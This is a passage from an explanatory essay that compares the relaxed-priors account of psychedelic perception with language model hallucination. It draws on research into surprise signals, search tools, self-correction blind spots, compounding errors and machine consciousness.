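| Parts that promote answering amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Separate program decides | about 25% | 12.7% |

Putting more weight on abstaining prevented some unsupported answers, but it made the models decline almost as many additional questions that they should have answered. Only the separate program reduced both errors, by making better use of signals already in the network. The models mainly had trouble telling questions they should answer from those they should decline, and no single change in the weight of a prior can fix that.

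A language model may not need to be larger to distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no Māori can simply answer "I don't know", while a model with a little Māori has to assess whether it has enough to answer.

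## How a brain and a language model differ as predictors

In the relaxed-priors account, the brain keeps comparing its expectations with incoming signals, adjusts how much weight it gives to each, and can act to find out more. A language model that invents a poet's birthday does little of this while it answers. Some of these differences invalidate the comparison with psychedelics, while others only limit how far it applies.

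### Correcting errors before answering

In predictive coding, perception is a loop that repeats until the errors stop shrinking. The listener in the dark room starts with a belief of 0 degrees. The error from the ears, with a precision of 1, pulls the belief towards 10 degrees, and the prior, with a precision of 4, pulls it back towards 0. If each step moves the belief by a tenth of the difference between the two pulls, it goes to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and eventually settles at 2. Millidge and colleagues add that every layer of the hierarchy computes its own errors, whereas engineers train most artificial networks on a single error at the output.

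A language model has no such loop, because signals pass through its layers only once for each token. Training compares each prediction with the word that actually came next and penalizes the difference. When the model is answering someone, there is no such word to compare with, so an invented birthday produces no error signal.

However, a model also reads text it did not write, and it could register how improbable that text was. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for such a signal. They calculated the *surprise* of each incoming word from the probability the model had just given it, using the same formula as the training penalty. They also measured how widely the model spread its next prediction, as an entropy in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

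For the main experiment, they took a fixed piece of text, added a single word that the model considered more or less likely, and recorded how the spread of the next prediction changed. They did this with chat prompts and with passages from the web, using Llama-3.1-70B before and after post-training. The results roughly followed the formula

$$\frac{H'-H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

where $H$ is the entropy before the word arrived, $H'$ is the entropy afterwards and $S$ is the word's surprise. When a model draws words from its own probabilities, their average surprise equals $H$, so $S-H$ is the surprise beyond what the model should expect. The slope $a$ was similar in all the conditions, including the base model, so post-training did not create the effect. The constant $\beta$ was close to zero for web text but strongly negative for chat prompts. In a chat, the model's predictions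 narrowed even after a word that was exactly as surprising as expected.

To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers averaged its internal activity at each level of surprise, then pushed the network towards those averages. Pushing towards high surprise spread out the next prediction, and pushing towards low surprise narrowed it. The network also contained patterns that tracked entropy itself, but pushing along those patterns changed the output by no more than 0.06 nats.

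A language model therefore carries something like a prediction error while it answers, but the error only changes how widely the model spreads probability over possible next words. It doesn't make the network revise what it has already produced. This most resembles Friston and Parr's proposal that the brain uses the size of past errors to estimate precision. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test whether surprise reduces the weight of stored knowledge in particular or flattens every influence on the answer, as a higher temperature does. One test would be to push a model towards high surprise while it reads a document that contradicts a fact it learned in training.

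The signal would probably not detect an invented birthday anyway. If a model gives 365 dates equal probability, the entropy is 5.9 nats and the surprise of any date it draws is also 5.9 nats, so the excess is zero. By the formula, the model's next prediction in a chat should then become narrower, as if nothing had gone wrong. This example extends a formula fitted to single words, but it shows why a signal for unexpected text may not detect text that is unsupported.

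The missing loop limits the comparison but doesn't invalidate it. One line of arithmetic also gives the listener's answer of 2 degrees, and a network can combine a prompt with stored knowledge in a single pass. But without the loop, the model can't revise a poor first guess before it becomes a word in the answer.

### What sets the precision

Chemicals in the brain called neuromodulators change how strongly large populations of neurons respond to their inputs. This strength of response is called *gain*, and *Integrative Model for Interoception and Exteroception* (2025) treats it as the brain's way of weighting prediction errors. The brain can adjust gain from moment to moment. According to *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026), noradrenaline helps put an animal into an exploratory state, with higher arousal, more sensitive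 senses and faster learning.

*Neural noise enables accurate internal simulation of rare events* (2026) proposes that dopamine raises the weight of what the network has stored, while acetylcholine raises the gain on incoming signals and weakens those circulating within the network. For the listener, more dopamine would raise the prior's precision above 4, and more acetylcholine would raise the ears' precision above 1. The paper offers this as a way of looking at the systems, not as an established map. Other researchers assign the roles differently. *Integrative Model for Interoception and Exteroception* links dopamine to the precision of signals from inside the body. The claim that neuromodulators control gain is therefore better supported than any claim about which chemical controls which precision.

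Psychedelics act directly on the brain's neuromodulatory system because they bind to a receptor for serotonin, a neuromodulator. An ordinary transformer (the type of network behind most language models) has no separate system that could play the same role. *Neurotransmitters as a Missing Dimension in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that existing substitutes are a coarse approximation because they follow schedules fixed in advance.

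Engineers have built closer imitations. *GAIN* (2026) describes a method that multiplies each part of the attention mechanism's output by its own factor. Multiplying a neuron's response changes its strength but not what the neuron responds to, whereas adding to the response can change both. But *GAIN*'s factors can be folded into the network's weights, so they are the same for every question and cannot rise when a source looks unreliable. In *NeuMoSync* (2026), one modulator rises when the network starts a new task and falls as the task becomes familiar, a pattern the designers tentatively compare with noradrenaline. But this happens while the network is learning, not while a finished model answers questions.

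In ordinary models, the best candidates are the surprise signal and the direction that shifts a model between its prompt and its stored knowledge. An engineer can adjust a model along that direction by hand, but there is little evidence that models make this adjustment themselves according to reliability. The surprise signal does act automatically, from word to word. But a question about an obscure poet's birthday may contain no surprising words, so the signal may not change when caution is most needed.

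This difference rules out one version of the comparison, in which a language model gives an unsupported answer because its precision has temporarily dropped. A psychedelic temporarily disturbs a system that normally works better, but when a chatbot invents a reference, its weights and temperature are the same as when it answered the previous question correctly. An engineer could still deliberately weaken a model's stored knowledge in an experiment, but that would imitate the drug's effect without explaining everyday errors.

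### Looking again

Someone who is unsure where a voice is coming from can turn their head, ask the speaker to repeat something or switch on a light. As they gather evidence, the strength of their prior matters less. After one sound from 10 degrees, the listener estimates 2 degrees with the strong prior and 5 with the relaxed one. After 16 independent sounds from the same place, the estimates are 8 and 9.4 degrees. A language model without tools can't gather more evidence in this way. It has only its prompt, and reading the same sentence again adds no information, although models do give extra weight to repeated claims.

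Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, think this difference is very deep. Their colleagues include Karl Friston, who helped devise the relaxed-priors account, and the philosopher Andy Clark. They accept that brains and generative AI both rely on models that predict their inputs. But an animal learns its model by acting and predicting how its actions will change what it senses, so a bad model soon makes predictions that turn out wrong. A language model learns from text that somebody else selected. They conclude that it lacks the foundation real understanding requires, and call such systems "passive AI".

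Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues develop the argument with a robot that has to pass someone a fragile cup. A child has handled and dropped things before learning the word "fragile", so the word attaches to something the child already knows. Robot developers often work in the opposite order, starting with a language model and adding vision and movement. The paper's conclusions are more cautious than its predecessor's. Pezzulo and colleagues say that it is unclear whether passive training will run into a fundamental limit, and that active and passive learning might lead to similar representations of some things, such as space.

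Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, had already answered an early version of the argument. They argue that passivity is a matter of degree, because a model's words affect the world. People follow its plans, other software runs its output, and some of its text ends up on the web, where a later model may learn from it. But the model lacks fast feedback from these effects. When they wrote, developers trained a new model about once a year, and little of what happened in use reached the next round of training.

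Models that can search the web have a much faster route, and researchers have measured its effect on false claims. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models difficult questions about law, medicine, research and programming, with two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim, and an automated judge retrieved and checked the sources. With search, the average rate of unsupported output fell from 60% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 54% to 38% for GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode. Newer models have since replaced both.

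| Model | Faulty reference | Claim that its reference does not support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7% | 30% |

Searching nearly eliminated invented references, but the models still often attributed claims to real papers that did not contain them. One reason is that many papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found, so they described papers they had not read. The results also varied by subject, and search made Claude slightly worse at programming.

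Images also help less than one might expect. *MM-Snowball* (2026) tests models on conversations about a picture in which a question contains a false assumption about the picture, and later questions refer back to the false detail as "it" or "they". A person who doubted the question would look at the picture. The models could still see it, but they tended to stay consistent with the conversation instead.

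The lack of fresh evidence limits the comparison to a degree that depends on the model's tools. It doesn't rule the comparison out, because a person lying with closed eyes on psilocybin also receives little new information about the outside world. The argument that AI learns passively also doesn't explain by itself why models invent birthdays. Handling cups teaches a child what "fragile" means, but physical experience can't reveal when an obscure poet was born. An active learner might get better at judging when to look something up. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues similarly suggest that AI systems should keep track of what they don't know so they can seek it out.

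### Reading one's own words

The image on the retina slides both when a person turns an eye normally and when they press gently on its side, but only pressing makes the world seem to jump. Helmholtz proposed that the brain keeps a record of its commands to the eye muscles and uses it to cancel the image movement they cause. Neuroscientists call such a record an *efference copy* or *corollary discharge*. It lets the brain discount sensations it caused itself and concentrate on those that come from outside.

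A language model's output immediately becomes part of its input. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to a person who can't tell their own actions from outside influences, as in the psychiatric condition called delusion of control. That comparison now looks too strong for post-trained models. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five models answer the same 20 questions, then gave each model all the replies. Every model made narrower predictions on its own replies than on any other model's. Very small models barely showed this difference, and Llama's base model did not show it.

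Models can also detect when someone else has written the start of their reply. The researchers asked Llama to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but began its reply with "Haggis is". Its later predictions were more spread out than when the user had asked about haggis directly. When told that it might not have written the opening, the model could often say correctly whether it had. Its answers depended on a separate comparison with what it had been set to write about, not on the surprise signal. A model's statements about its own text can therefore come from a different process than the one that widens or narrows its predictions.

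Telling its own words apart would help a model if it then checked them more carefully. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found the reverse. Tsui placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. A model that has apparently just written that 1 + 1 is 3 may simply stop there, but corrects the user who writes it. Tsui's measure of this blind spot is

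$$1 - \frac{\text{share corrected in its own reply}}{\text{share corrected in the user's message}}$$

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models that do not reason before answering. At that level, a model that corrects 80% of the mistakes in a user's message would correct only about 28% of them if they appeared in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the gap, so the models had the knowledge they needed. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes this to their training data, which contains many examples of a writer noticing and fixing a mistake, while ordinary post-training data contains almost none.

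The mistakes in this test were planted, which inflates the effect. When Tsui tested models on their own errors, they caught only 4% to 11% of the ones shown to them in a user's message. They may not have known enough to correct most of the rest.

An uncorrected error can also cause new ones. Even if every step of a task has a 99% chance of success, the chance of finishing without a mistake drops below half after 69 steps. At 95% it takes only 14. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) showed that the chance of success at each step also falls as mistakes accumulate. The models in the study kept a running total, looking up one number per turn in a list they were given. The researchers edited the conversation history to vary how many of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100.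 Making models larger fixed the problems caused by long conversations, but not the drop in accuracy caused by earlier errors.

Sinha and colleagues attribute the effect to the models' training. A network that has learned to produce the most likely continuation of a text will follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Reasoning models were again an exception, and were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. They did not refer back to those answers while working out the new one.

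*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows the same dependence in a simpler form. A small model numbered a long series of records and, when left alone, made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's earlier output. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never recovered. When each new message included the correct count, it recovered within two steps. The model had kept the count right by copying from its own output, which works as long as that output is correct.

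The evidence from more natural conversations is less clear. The models in Fan and colleagues' study made more unsupported claims in later turns on subjects that required citations, and between 3% and 20% of the faulty references from the first turn came up again. But programming errors became rarer in later turns, apparently because the questions became narrower. Harder questions in later turns could likewise explain part of the rise in the other subjects. Errors can also become harder to spot. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) reports that when each model in a chain reworked the previous one's text, the share of false statements that could be caught fell from 72% to 51% after three rounds.

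Suppose a chatbot gives the poet's birth month as March, drawn from twelve equally likely months, and the user then asks for her star sign. The model may now give "Pisces" a high probability because it follows from March, even though March was close to a random choice. This partly resembles the way a false insight under psychedelics is supposed to harden into a firm belief. However, the model had no firm belief about the month to loosen, and it relies on its earlier statement without an "aha" moment. The example also differs from a relaxed prior, because the model gives its earlier statement too much weight, not too little.

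### What lasts

Psychedelics may change the connections between neurons as well as their firing, as the growth of spines in West and colleagues' mice suggests.

When someone raises a language model's temperature for an afternoon, its weights are the same at the end as at the beginning. A false statement influences the rest of its own conversation, but a new conversation starts without it. Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways in which a model's output could leave a lasting mark:

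1. People publish the output on the web, and developers include it in the training text for a later model.
2. Developers use conversations with the model to train its next version.
3. The model's weights change continuously while people use it.

Only the third is much like learning in an animal. In the other two, a developer has to decide to train the model, and training produces a new version, possibly months later.

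Because of this difference, the comparison fails for lasting effects. In the annealing picture, a belief remains in a different valley after the drug wears off. When an operator turns the temperature back down, a model behaves exactly as it did before. Nothing in sampling corresponds to the therapeutic benefit claimed for psychedelics or to lasting visual disturbances. A drug's immediate effects can still be compared with a single answer, because the relaxed-priors account does not require synapses to change during the first few hours.

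### Whether anything is experienced

A person who sees a wall breathe is having an experience, whether or not they report it. Readers identify a chatbot's unsupported answer by checking it against other sources. For example, they can search a library catalogue to find out whether it invented a reference, without knowing what, if anything, the model experienced.

Most researchers doubt that today's language models are conscious, but they disagree about why and about what would change their minds. Functionalists hold that experience depends on how a system processes information, whatever it is made of, so a program could in principle have experiences. For them, the question is whether language models have the right organisation. Others tie experience to life. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues suggest that emotions may be the brain's estimates of the state of its body, and that a lasting sense of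 self may come from regulating that body to stay alive. On this view, even a system that writes well about feelings lacks the basis for feelings like ours if it has no body to maintain.

*The role of active inference in conscious awareness* takes a third approach. It proposes that what a person consciously perceives can change only through active inference, which means acting, or adjusting precision, to test predictions. This requirement is broad, since almost any control of gain that serves a plan meets it. It is also only a necessary condition, so meeting it, perhaps by choosing when to search, would not make a model conscious. Kulveit and colleagues expect models to become more self-aware as they receive more information about the results of their actions, but by this they mean that the models will have better information about themselves, which is different from feeling anything.

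Part of the relaxed-priors account can hold despite this uncertainty, because priors, precision and prediction errors are quantities that researchers can estimate even in a rat, which cannot describe its inner life. The account's claims about feeling do not carry over, including the link between precision and felt confidence and the relief of finding an explanation. Using those claims to explain a chatbot's tone assumes that the chatbot has feelings.

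A language model's errors can't settle whether it has experiences. Under Bayes' theorem, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than under the other. A model without experiences will invent birthdays if its training rewards guessing, and so will a model with experiences that had the same training. If the invented birthday is equally probable either way, the odds don't change. Such mistakes also don't show that a model lacks experiences, since people have experiences and still state false things with conviction. Even a chatbot's report of seeing a wall breathe would add very little evidence, because its training text contains thousands of such reports from people.
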